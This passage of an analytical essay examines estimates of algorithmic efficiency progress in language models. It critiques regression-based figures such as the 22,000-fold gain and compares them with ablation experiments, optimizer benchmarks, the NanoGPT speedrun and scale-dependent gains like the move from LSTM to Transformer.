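Forecasters still rely on these numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 8.4 months for language models and the nine months for image recognition as two of its four measures of efficiency progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a different method and estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. They start from the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, and they assume that the compute companies spend on experiments drives algorithmic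 progress. Their result is consistent with the eight-month estimate, as they say, but that estimate's interval is so wide that many other results would be too.

### What the 22,000-fold figure covers

Ho and colleagues calculate that software progress from 2014 to 2023 improved performance as much as increasing compute about 22,000-fold would have. Their dataset begins in 2012, but they start the count in 2014 because the earliest model whose training compute they know dates from that year.

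The 22,000-fold total fits the pooled halving time of 7.5 months. Nine years contain 14.4 such periods, and 2^14.4 is about 21,600. With the halving time rounded to 8 months, the total is about 11,600 over nine years and about 93,000 over eleven. Citations of the 22,000 figure should therefore include the years it covers.

They multiply this by a roughly million-fold growth in physical compute to get a 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute. The million-fold figure is generous, since the doubling time they base it on, about six months, gives growth of around 260,000-fold over nine years and reaches a million-fold only after ten.

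Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues found no saving of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they call the calculation a naive extrapolation. The calculation also assumes that each innovation saves the same factor at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute based on experiments.

Ho and colleagues divided the credit for actual improvements using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. In the preprint's figures, larger models account for 49% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, and more data accounts for 32%, which leaves 19% for software. Across the whole study, they attribute 60% to 95% of the gains to scale. Software progress could still have been rapid, since compute was growing even faster.

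They also estimated the Transformer's contribution by allowing Transformers a lower loss in the formula than other networks of the same size and date. The difference was 4.6%, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 46. The NeurIPS version puts the gain at 9.6 times. Loss falls so slowly with compute in the fitted formula that a small difference in loss translates to a large and uncertain multiple of compute.

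### Why the split between data and parameters is unreliable

At face value, the preprint's estimates attribute nearly all software progress to the use of data, with β′ at 0.90 and α′ at 0.06. In the NeurIPS version, the share for parameter efficiency is almost always zero. These results do not mean that better architectures did little.

Each model in the dataset has one loss, which is the sum of a parameter term and a data term. Both terms shrink over the years. If the parameter term shrinks more slowly and the data term more quickly, the predicted losses stay nearly the same, so the regression can fit the observed losses almost equally well with different pairs of yearly rates.

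The resampled fits show this trade-off, as α_year and β_year tend to have opposite signs. The preprint's 95% interval runs from −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and from −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year, so either could be zero. Their sum is estimated much more precisely and is positive in 95% of the fits. Ho and colleagues can therefore obtain a statistically significant rate for compute without one for parameters or data.

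Telling the two apart would require a dataset with models from many different years in which one term clearly dominates, such as large models trained on little text and small models trained on a great deal. Even then, "data efficiency" would remain ambiguous, because a model that reaches the same loss with half the tokens may have better text or a training method that extracts more from each token. The formula does not separate these possibilities, so the estimate cannot be divided into gains from data selection and gains from the model recipe.

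### One capability score from many benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a narrow measure, and the 2024 dataset ends in 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues instead used 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models. They gave each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and fitted

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, in the way that chess ratings link players who have never met. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers fixed both with one benchmark, WinoGrande. Neither dates nor compute enter this step, which means that the capability scores do not presuppose any rate of progress.

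The second step relates capability to training compute F:

C_m = k ln F + b

Here b is the quality of a model's software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To prevent differences in software from affecting k, it was estimated within families of models trained with the same recipe at several sizes. k averages 0.168 across three generations of Llama models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

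The answer depends heavily on which models supply k:

| Source of the slope k | k | Factor a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7 to 50) |
| All models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) |
| All models, fitted together with release date | about 0.12 | 20 (7 to 40) |

Estimates across the three families range from 1 to 50 times a year. The upper part of that range comes from Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues do not know why its slope is so low. They are more suspicious of that estimate but had no strong reason to drop it. Adding distilled models, which brought in a fourth family from Qwen, lowered the central estimate from 6 to 5 times a year. When they followed the models with the best software for their compute, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was 9.

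The estimates in the last two rows of the table use much the same information but differ by a factor of seven. For the first of these rows, the researchers fitted one line to capability and compute across all models. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the slope of this line includes some of the software's effect. As the researchers point out, this makes k too high and the rate too low. For the last row, they used ordinary least squares regression to estimate the effects of compute and date together. They report the factor of 20 and a yearly gain of 0.37 units, which imply the slope of 0.12. This method avoids that bias, but it depends on whether the data are sufficient to distinguish the two effects.

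### When compute and date rise together

Training compute and release date are collinear, meaning they move together so closely that it is hard to separate their effects with a regression.

Suppose that every developer quadruples its training compute each year and that ln L falls by 0.10 a year. If the slope b is 0.05, compute accounts for 0.069 of the yearly fall and software for the other 0.031, which makes the software factor e^(0.031/0.05), or about 1.8 a year. If b is 0.03, compute accounts for 0.042 and the software factor is about 7 a year. Both values of b fit the data perfectly, and collecting more models on the same trend would not show which is right.

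The regression estimates b from models that depart from the common trend, such as small models released late and large models released early. These departures are not random. A laboratory may train a small model late because it lacks money, or because it has found a method that makes a small model good enough. The estimate of b depends on which reason is more common.

### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

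Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what happens when laboratories choose their budgets based on how good their methods are. He starts from the 2024 paper's assumption that software quality depends only on the year. This is hard to believe literally, because it implies that Anthropic, xAI and a university group would all have equally good algorithms in 2025.

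He adds a term ε for how far a model's software is ahead of or behind the average for its year. To keep the algebra short, he ignores the limit from model size and the floor E, which leaves

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

The analyst observes D and Y but not ε, so the fitted formula omits the last term. If ε is uncorrelated with D, the omission only adds noise. If laboratories with better software also use more data, the estimate of β is too high because it includes part of the effect of the better software.

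Let r be the true rate of progress, β_year/β, and let d be the yearly growth of ln D. Let κ be the covariance of ln D and ε, divided by the variance that remains in ln D after removing its trend over time. Whitfill's result then simplifies to

estimated rate = (r − κd) / (1 + κ)

provided that κ is greater than −1. A positive κ makes the estimate too low, and a negative κ makes it too high. With r = 1 and d = 1, the true factor is 2.7 a year. If κ is 0.2, the regression gives 1.9, and if κ is −0.2, it gives 4.5.

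Collinearity makes selection bias worse. When time accounts for nearly all the variation in dataset size, the variance in the denominator of κ is small, so even a slight tendency for better laboratories to choose larger or smaller datasets produces a large bias.

Whitfill argues that κ could plausibly be positive or negative. It would be positive if firms that are good at assembling large datasets are also good at algorithms. It would be negative if firms with better algorithms can release the leading model without using much data and see no reason to use more.

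#### How large the bias might be

To gauge the size of the problem, Whitfill ran a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true rate at 0.45 in log units, about half of what that study found, and varied the correlation between ε and ln D, with 1,000 runs for each value. The regression estimated a rate of 0.165 when the correlation was 0.5 and 0.93 when it was −0.5. Expressed as yearly factors, the true rate was 1.6 and the estimates were 1.2 and 2.5.

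The second result is close to the preprint's 0.90 for data efficiency, so a moderate negative correlation could have doubled the published rate. Whitfill warns against taking the exact magnitudes seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ within a year.

Whitfill also offers some evidence that the sign is negative. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas the regression gives 0.04. Since the rate is β_year/β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would cut it by a factor of about nine. He calls this a first pass and notes that the two values could differ for many other reasons.

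His algebra suggests that selection bias cannot be the whole explanation. Selection that pushed β down from 0.37 to 0.04 would also have pushed β_year up by 0.33 times d, the yearly growth in ln D. The published β_year is 0.036, so if ln D grew by more than about 0.11 a year, the true β_year would have to be negative, meaning that software got worse. Language-model datasets grew far faster than that.

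Ho and colleagues give another explanation for the low exponent. Around 80% of the models in their dataset with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and in that range the leading scaling laws have similar slopes despite their different exponents. The gap in β is a good reason to distrust the fitted formula, but it does not show that progress was nine times slower.

The same check on the Rosetta Stone data gives less cause for concern. Ordinary least squares implies a slope of about 0.12, compared with an average of 0.168 within model families. A negative κ would produce a slope that is too low, and the low slope favours the estimate of 6 times a year over that of 20. The evidence is thin because there are only three families, and their own slopes run from 0.12 to 0.20.

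### Data that would separate them

A partial remedy is to estimate a separate level of software quality for each developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relates the logarithm of benchmark error to the logarithm of compute, with a separate constant for each developer and for each period. The developer constants account for any laboratory's lasting advantage, and the period constants allow progress to be uneven. The estimates would still be biased if a laboratory discovered a better method and changed its budget in response, because its constant stays the same across periods. The data also included few parameter and token counts for large proprietary models.

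Comparing many models of the same size from different years would reduce the dependence on a fitted slope. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones, of models from 2022 to 2026. It estimates a high quantile of the scores, rather than the average, at each level of pretraining compute. This quantile is close to the best score that developers achieved with that much compute. Analysts can then check whether it changes from one period to the next at the same compute. However, the scores include gains from post-training, so a change in the quantile would not isolate improvements in pretraining.

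Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument, an event that changes how much compute laboratories use without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A delayed shipment of chips may not qualify, because engineers who are short of chips have a strong reason to find more efficient methods. He also suggests running experiments in which the researcher assigns the compute and the algorithm. These would supply observations that public records lack, such as a model trained with a 2018 recipe and 2025 levels of compute, which no company has a commercial reason to train.

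## Experiments that remove one improvement at a time

In an ablation, the kind of experiment Whitfill recommends, a researcher trains a model with a modern recipe, then swaps one component for its older equivalent and trains again. Comparing the compute that the two versions need to reach the same loss gives the component's compute-equivalent gain.

Removing one improvement at a time avoids both collinearity and selection bias. But these experiments are usually affordable only with small models, and poor tuning of either version, with or without the improvement, distorts the result.

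### What single components contribute

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text with 20 tokens per parameter. One run takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP by the 6ND rule. They tried at least three learning rates (the size of the training steps) for each version and compared the models at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered model could reach. At that loss, a model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely ones, so the comparison covers only an early stage of learning.

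| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Place of normalization | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules compared | | Under 1.05 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

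The activation function is the nonlinear step inside each layer, and the position encoding gives the model information about token order. Normalization rescales the numbers that pass through the network, which keeps training stable. SGD is the simplest common optimizer, while AdamW adapts the step size for each parameter.

These gains depend on the setting. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from rotary encoding at 44%, while the earlier estimates they cite include 10% to 30% and 70%. They expect the gain to depend on how many tokens the model reads at a time, and their model read only 128. They measured AdamW's advantage with 64 sequences per training step, and found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD using more than 128 sequences per step.

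### Four components reverted together

If gains multiply, reverting several components at once should reduce efficiency by a factor equal to the product of their separate gains. To check, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with the older activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule, but kept AdamW. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. (The first four rows of the table multiply to 3.43, and a schedule gain of 3% or 4% would account for the rest of the 3.55.)

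On a logarithmic scale, that is less than a quarter of the predicted improvement. Gundlach and colleagues therefore divide the measured total among the components in proportion to the logarithms of their separate gains. This reduces the gain credited to rotary encoding from 1.44 to about 1.09.

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a total gain of 21.7, but they measured 7.9. This mostly repeats the first confirmation, because the 21.7 is a single measured gain of about 6.1 for the whole step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, multiplied by the same 3.55. The two predictions are therefore too high by almost the same factor, 2.67 and 2.75.

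The size of the shortfall also depends on how it is measured. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from scaling laws fitted to models of many sizes. The 1.33 is an extrapolation, because the fits use only points from 10^16 FLOP upwards and a modern Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at around 10^15. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report that individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9. The 2.7 is the fairer number to compare with 3.55, the product of the component gains, because those gains come from runs at a single model size. It is still smaller than the product, but by a factor of 1.3.

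### Removing parts and adding them

Gundlach and colleagues compare these experiments to putting a Model T's engine into a modern car. The engine may run far worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so someone who tested each old part this way would overestimate how much each invention contributed. Similarly, the older components of a Transformer may have worked well together but work badly among newer ones.

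If this is right, adding new parts to an old model should give the opposite error. Suppose a model needs 100 units of compute with two improvements, 180 with either one alone and 200 with neither. The true combined gain is 2. Removing each improvement from the modern model suggests a gain of 1.8 for each, which multiplies to 3.24. Adding each to the old model suggests a gain of 1.11 for each, which multiplies to 1.23. With two components, the product from removal times the product from addition always equals the square of the combined gain, so if one product is too high, the other must be too low.

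This pattern reverses when two improvements solve the same problem. Suppose either one alone cuts the requirement from 200 to 110, and both together cut it to 100, a twofold gain. Multiplying the gains measured by removing each improvement gives a total of only 1.21, while multiplying the gains measured by adding each one gives 3.3.

The shortfall in the Retro test is therefore a sign that the four components depend on one another. A paper that introduces a technique usually measures what it adds to an existing model. Multiplying these published gains overstates the combined gain when the techniques do some of the same work, but the Retro test provides no evidence of such overlap.

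The two-component rule also gives a rough reason to prefer the footnote's figure. If the four components behaved like two, a combined gain of 1.33 would mean that the gains from adding each one separately to the old model multiply to 0.5, so on balance the components would slow it down. A combined gain of 2.7 implies a product of about 2, which is easier to believe.

Imperfect tuning could produce a similar shortfall even if the parts were independent. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate of each altered model but kept other settings, such as weight decay (a slight shrinking of the parameters at each step), at the modern recipe's values. If this made every altered model need 10% more compute than it would with full tuning, the product of the four gains would include that penalty four times, while the Retro Transformer's gain would include it once. The product would then be too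 high by a factor of 1.1^3, or 1.33, relative to the Retro Transformer's gain, which is enough to explain the gap between 3.55 and 2.7.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added components to a model instead of removing them. They started with an older design, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and trained each version for 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain as 50,000 divided by the number of steps the improved model needed to match the unimproved model's final loss.

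| Added to the old model | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.836 | 1.421 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.870 | 1.350 |
| FlashAttention | 1.063 | 1.000 |
| Product of the three | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| Measured with all three | 3.483 | 1.800 |

The combined gains are within about 6% of the products. FlashAttention should not change the number of steps needed, so its factor of 1.063 is probably noise, and the combined gains fall short of the products by no more than that. If these parts had depended strongly on one another, the combined gain would have been well above the product.

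This is only weak evidence against the Model T account, because rotary encoding is the only change that both studies tested. The results also depend on the target loss. In the larger model, normalization had the higher gain, but the model with rotary encoding finished with a much lower loss (3.398 against 3.498). Together, the two studies suggest that multiplying the gains from a few components can give a combined gain that is nearly right or badly wrong, depending on the components.

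### Optimizers and weak baselines

Research on optimizers shows how much a poorly tuned baseline can inflate a gain. Several papers claim that their new optimizers train language models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these papers run AdamW with settings taken from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

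Better tuning is still real progress for anyone who had been using the old settings, but counting it more than once overstates the total gain. If two new optimizers each look twice as fast as the same badly tuned AdamW, multiplying their gains gives a factor of 4. Yet the whole improvement might be a factor of 2, which tuning AdamW properly could have provided without either new optimizer.

Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly lowered the loss, until no further change helped. They then estimated how many tokens AdamW would need to match each other optimizer's final loss, and divided that by the number of tokens the other optimizer had used.

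No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best results came from optimizers such as Muon, which adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole instead of treating every parameter separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, with the most training data, Muon's average benchmark score was no better than AdamW's (66.98 against 67.15).

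Small departures from the best learning rate often reversed the ranking of two optimizers. Rankings also changed during training as the learning rate fell, so Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished runs. This concern applies to Sanderson and colleagues' method, because it compares an improved model partway through its run with a baseline at the end of its own run.

Careful studies can still rank optimizers differently. A concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size, because the most thoroughly tuned experiments in that benchmark processed at most 0.1 million tokens per step, while their own processed at least 0.4 million.

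Later work finds gains smaller than the twofold ones claimed earlier, but leaves open whether the advantage lasts in larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again finds Muon with weight decay about 10% ahead of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. A new variant is 20% to 30% ahead, and its lead grows with longer training. The variant also reached a lower loss than AdamW in a model with 8 billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

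*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a reported improvement to Muon's weight decay. At small scale, about 90% of the advantage disappeared once the ordinary version was tuned equally carefully. The remaining share of the original advantage grew from about 10% to 21% as the number of active parameters rose eightfold.

The answer also depends on what the researcher holds equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small models. Muon won all 20 paired tests with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when measured by training time, because the test's Muon code took up more than half of that time. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation can keep the overhead below 10%. Muon was also more sensitive to tuning. With a randomly chosen configuration, its expected shortfall on the study's validation measure was 13.66%, against 7.52% for AdamW.

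The older models in Gundlach and colleagues' study may also be weak baselines. They acknowledge that undiscovered settings could significantly narrow the gaps they measured, and they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The gains they measured for each component are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the conditions they tested.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a longer series of improvements added one after another. In its main track, contributors try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each new record usually builds on the code of the last. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records.

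| Record | Main change | Minutes | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting code | 45.0 | |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | Muon | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 4 | Improved Muon | 22.3 | 1.12 |
| 5 | New activation function and other design changes | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 6 | Muon's extra work shared among the chips | 13.1 | 1.16 |
| 7 | Newer version of the PyTorch software library | 12.0 | 1.09 |
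| 8 | Separate parameters for input and output tokens | 10.8 | 1.11 |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers and other changes | 8.2 | 1.32 |
| 10 | Lower-precision arithmetic | 7.8 | 1.05 |

The gains multiply to 5.8, which matches the total reduction from 45 to 7.8 minutes, apart from rounding. The two figures must match because each gain is measured with all the earlier changes in place, so the match doesn't show whether the improvements interact. Each improvement could have produced a different gain if they had been added in a different order. Record 2 also combines a new component with better tuning of the starting code.

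The order also matters for small savings. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 later changes that each saved roughly half a second to four seconds. Saving three seconds shortens a three-minute run by less than 2%, but a 1.43-minute run by 3.5%.

That was the record in March 2026. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors since May 2024, for a total speedup of 31 times. It classified each record by how original the idea was. Fairly routine changes, such as adjusting settings or adopting a new software library, and moderately difficult adaptations together produced a speedup of about 21 times. Deeper ideas, including Muon, multiplied that by about 1.5.

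A speedup of 31 times in 22 months is about 6.5 times a year, but this is not the field's rate of progress. METR found that the first 20 records mostly came from importing or adapting techniques already developed elsewhere. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a follow-up by Gundlach or one of his co-authors, spreads the gains over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and arrives at 1.61 times a year. It attributes nearly all of the speedup since 2024 to using fewer FLOP, and a factor of only about 1.1 to running them faster. The author estimated the FLOP counts with the help of AI models.

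The follow-up also compares the speedrun with the earlier experiments. For 2019 to 2023, the experiments predict a gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77 times. The author suspects both that contributors have over-optimized for this one benchmark and that the experiments missed some innovations. Another possible reason for the gap is that the average rate assumes steady progress. If more of the gain came after 2023, the speedrun's figure for the earlier years would be lower.

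The speedrun has the opposite problem to a weak baseline, because contributors tune the newest version intensively for one model size and one target. In a separate track, they can change only the optimizer, schedules, initialization and some settings, and they compete to use the fewest training steps. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* reports that the AdamW baseline took 5,625 steps. By May 2026 the best human entry took 2,990. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how AI agents then tried about 10,000 runs and lowered the record to 2,930, a 2% improvement. AdamW took 1.9 times as many steps as this record, a larger gain than any optimizer achieved in Wen and colleagues' controlled comparison. Some of the gain may not carry over to other models.

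METR also points out that the list of records includes only ideas that worked, so it shows how much the improvements saved but not how many failed attempts they required.

### Techniques the ablations leave out

In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested six innovations when the field has produced more than 40. The reader's list includes variants of Muon, training models to predict several tokens at once, and ways to compress the memory a model uses for long texts. One of the paper's authors replied that the study covers 2012 to the first half of 2023, and that many of these techniques are important but came later.

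The reply is fair, since the study set out to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate for the same period. It also means that the ablations don't set an upper limit on the current rate of progress. But even if many techniques are missing, the missing gain may not be large. The reader credited Muon with a factor of about 2, well above the 1.1 to 1.4 that Wen and colleagues measured. Byrnes guesses that all the learning-algorithm tricks the study left out would together give a factor of about 2.

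The study also did not test some improvements from the period it covers. Gundlach and colleagues account for these by multiplying the measured 7.9-fold gain by published estimates of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens, which gives a total of about 76. This assumes that the gains don't interact, which their own test gives reason to doubt. The 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain is still about 290 times larger, and none of the tuning errors or interactions measured so far is nearly large enough to account for the difference.

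## Experiments that test whether gains change with scale

The missing factor of 290 could come from improvements that have already been tested, if their savings grow with the size of the training run. An experiment at 10^15 FLOP would then understate what they save at 10^22 FLOP.

Anson Ho describes a similar puzzle in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. His best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold each year, which would make the newer recipe about a million times as efficient. But the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

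### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues define the gain f(C) so that a model trained with an older method on compute C performs as well as one trained with a newer method on compute C/f(C).

If f is constant, the gain is scale-invariant, and one experiment of any size is enough to measure it. If f rises with C, a small experiment underestimates the gain in large runs. f can also fall, as Muon's lead over AdamW did in larger models. f is undefined at losses that the older method can never reach.

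To test whether a gain changes with scale, researchers can train each method at many sizes, plot loss against compute on logarithmic scales, and compare the slopes of the lines. If the gain grows with scale, the lines diverge instead of running parallel.

### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues did this for the LSTM, the modern Transformer and their Retro Transformer, which has several older components. The Transformers had roughly 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. All of them learned from the same collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. For each architecture, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths and fitted a rule for choosing the rate at other sizes. They then took the lowest loss each architecture reached at each level of compute and fitted the formula

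L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the floor E.

| Architecture | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. To find the gain, set the LSTM's loss at compute C equal to the modern Transformer's loss at C/f:

39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 86.2 × (C/f)^(−0.093)

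Solving for f gives

f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 10^0.28, or 1.9.

C in this formula is the LSTM's compute. A developer who already uses Transformers would more naturally express the gain in terms of the Transformer's compute, which makes the exponent 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. A tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute then multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Both exponents describe the same lines. They differ because matching a tenfold larger Transformer run takes a 24-fold larger LSTM run.

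The gain grows from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a second, lower loss. The 29 depends partly on extrapolation. The fitted lines imply that an LSTM would need about 10^18 FLOP of training compute to match the Transformer at the lower loss, but the largest LSTM in the experiment used only about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule.

A poorly chosen LSTM could create a difference in slope unrelated to the architecture, so the researchers checked some obvious alternatives. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every scale. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was standard in older LSTM recipes, raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5. The researchers acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might have found settings with which LSTMs scale better.

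Almost all of the change in slope came from the Transformer itself. Going from the Retro to the modern version raised the exponent by only 0.004, and training the modern version with SGD instead of AdamW hardly changed the exponent. This fits an earlier classification by Sanderson and colleagues, who counted the Transformer as a compute-dependent advance and rotary encoding and layer normalization as compute-independent ones. Taken literally, though, even a difference of 0.004 would almost double the modern version's advantage over the Retro Transformer when extrapolated from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues treat that advantage as constant.

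### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and other researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022, a DeepMind team that trained a model called Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow at similar rates.

The difference becomes large in big runs. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives one with about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

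Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of following Kaplan's rule without training any new models. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct, used it to predict the loss with Kaplan's allocation, and worked out how much compute the better allocation would need for the same loss. The gain is

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 × C × (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

The expression in brackets is the predicted loss above the floor. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the first term, from the model's limited size, is 0.093, and the second, from limited data, is 0.433, so most of this loss comes from too little data. Their sum, 0.526, raised to the power 6.512 is 0.0153, and multiplying by the other factors gives 3.7.

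| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla allocation |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.01 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |

The two rules nearly agree at around 10^19 FLOP, so an experiment at that scale would show almost no benefit from switching. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that this is one reason the mistake lasted until 2022. The mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

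### Reconstructing the gain up to 2023

To estimate the total gain, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. This is their figure for 2023, based on the trend among notable models rather than each year's largest run.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
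| Improvements treated as scale-invariant | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The factor of 2.6 includes a published estimate of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs. The remaining factor of 1.3 is close to the gain measured between the Retro and modern Transformers.

Two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The researchers estimate that the total gain could be as low as 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, so the benefit of the same inventions depends heavily on the size of the training run.

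The gain credited to the Chinchilla correction is less certain than the total. The researchers calculated the first step, 352, by dividing the roughly 1,300-fold gap between the LSTM and the Retro Transformer by the correction of 3.7. If the correction were 2, the first step would rise to about 650 and the total would not change.

The regression's figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total of 3,360. The reconstruction leaves out better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying by the published estimates for these, 3 and 1.6, would bring the total to about 16,000, close to 22,000, but only if these gains don't interact with the others and are just as large at 10^22 FLOP.

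A 3,360-fold gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1 times a year. The researchers compare this rate with Ho and colleagues' figure of 2.83 times a year, but the 22,000-fold total covers only the nine years from 2014. Over nine years, a 3,360-fold gain would be about 2.5 times a year, so the yearly rates are closer than the comparison suggests.

Commentators often quote other totals because the paper's first version, from November 2025, gave different ones. For example, the 2026 ICML conference listing of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues still gives 6,930 for the period to 2023. Forethought quotes 21,400 for 2017 to 2025, and Ho's review discusses a gain of over 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP. Those larger figures refer to a later year and more compute, so their closeness to 22,000 does not confirm the regression's estimate for 2023.

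### How much the extrapolation can bear

The result depends mainly on a small difference between two exponents, 0.093 and 0.067. The 95% confidence intervals from the fits are no wider than ±0.001, but they reflect only how closely the points follow a line. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from tuning, the dataset and the assumed floor.

They tested how the total would change if the difference between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 FLOP and changed only the slope, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without fixing the line to any measured point, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first test is more informative because the second also changes the observed losses. The two large changes accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in every case.

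Over 11 years, the range from 485 to 35,860 corresponds to gains of between 1.8 and 2.6 times a year. The range includes the 22,000-fold estimate, so the experiments are consistent with the regression's total, but they would also have been consistent with a total 40 times smaller.

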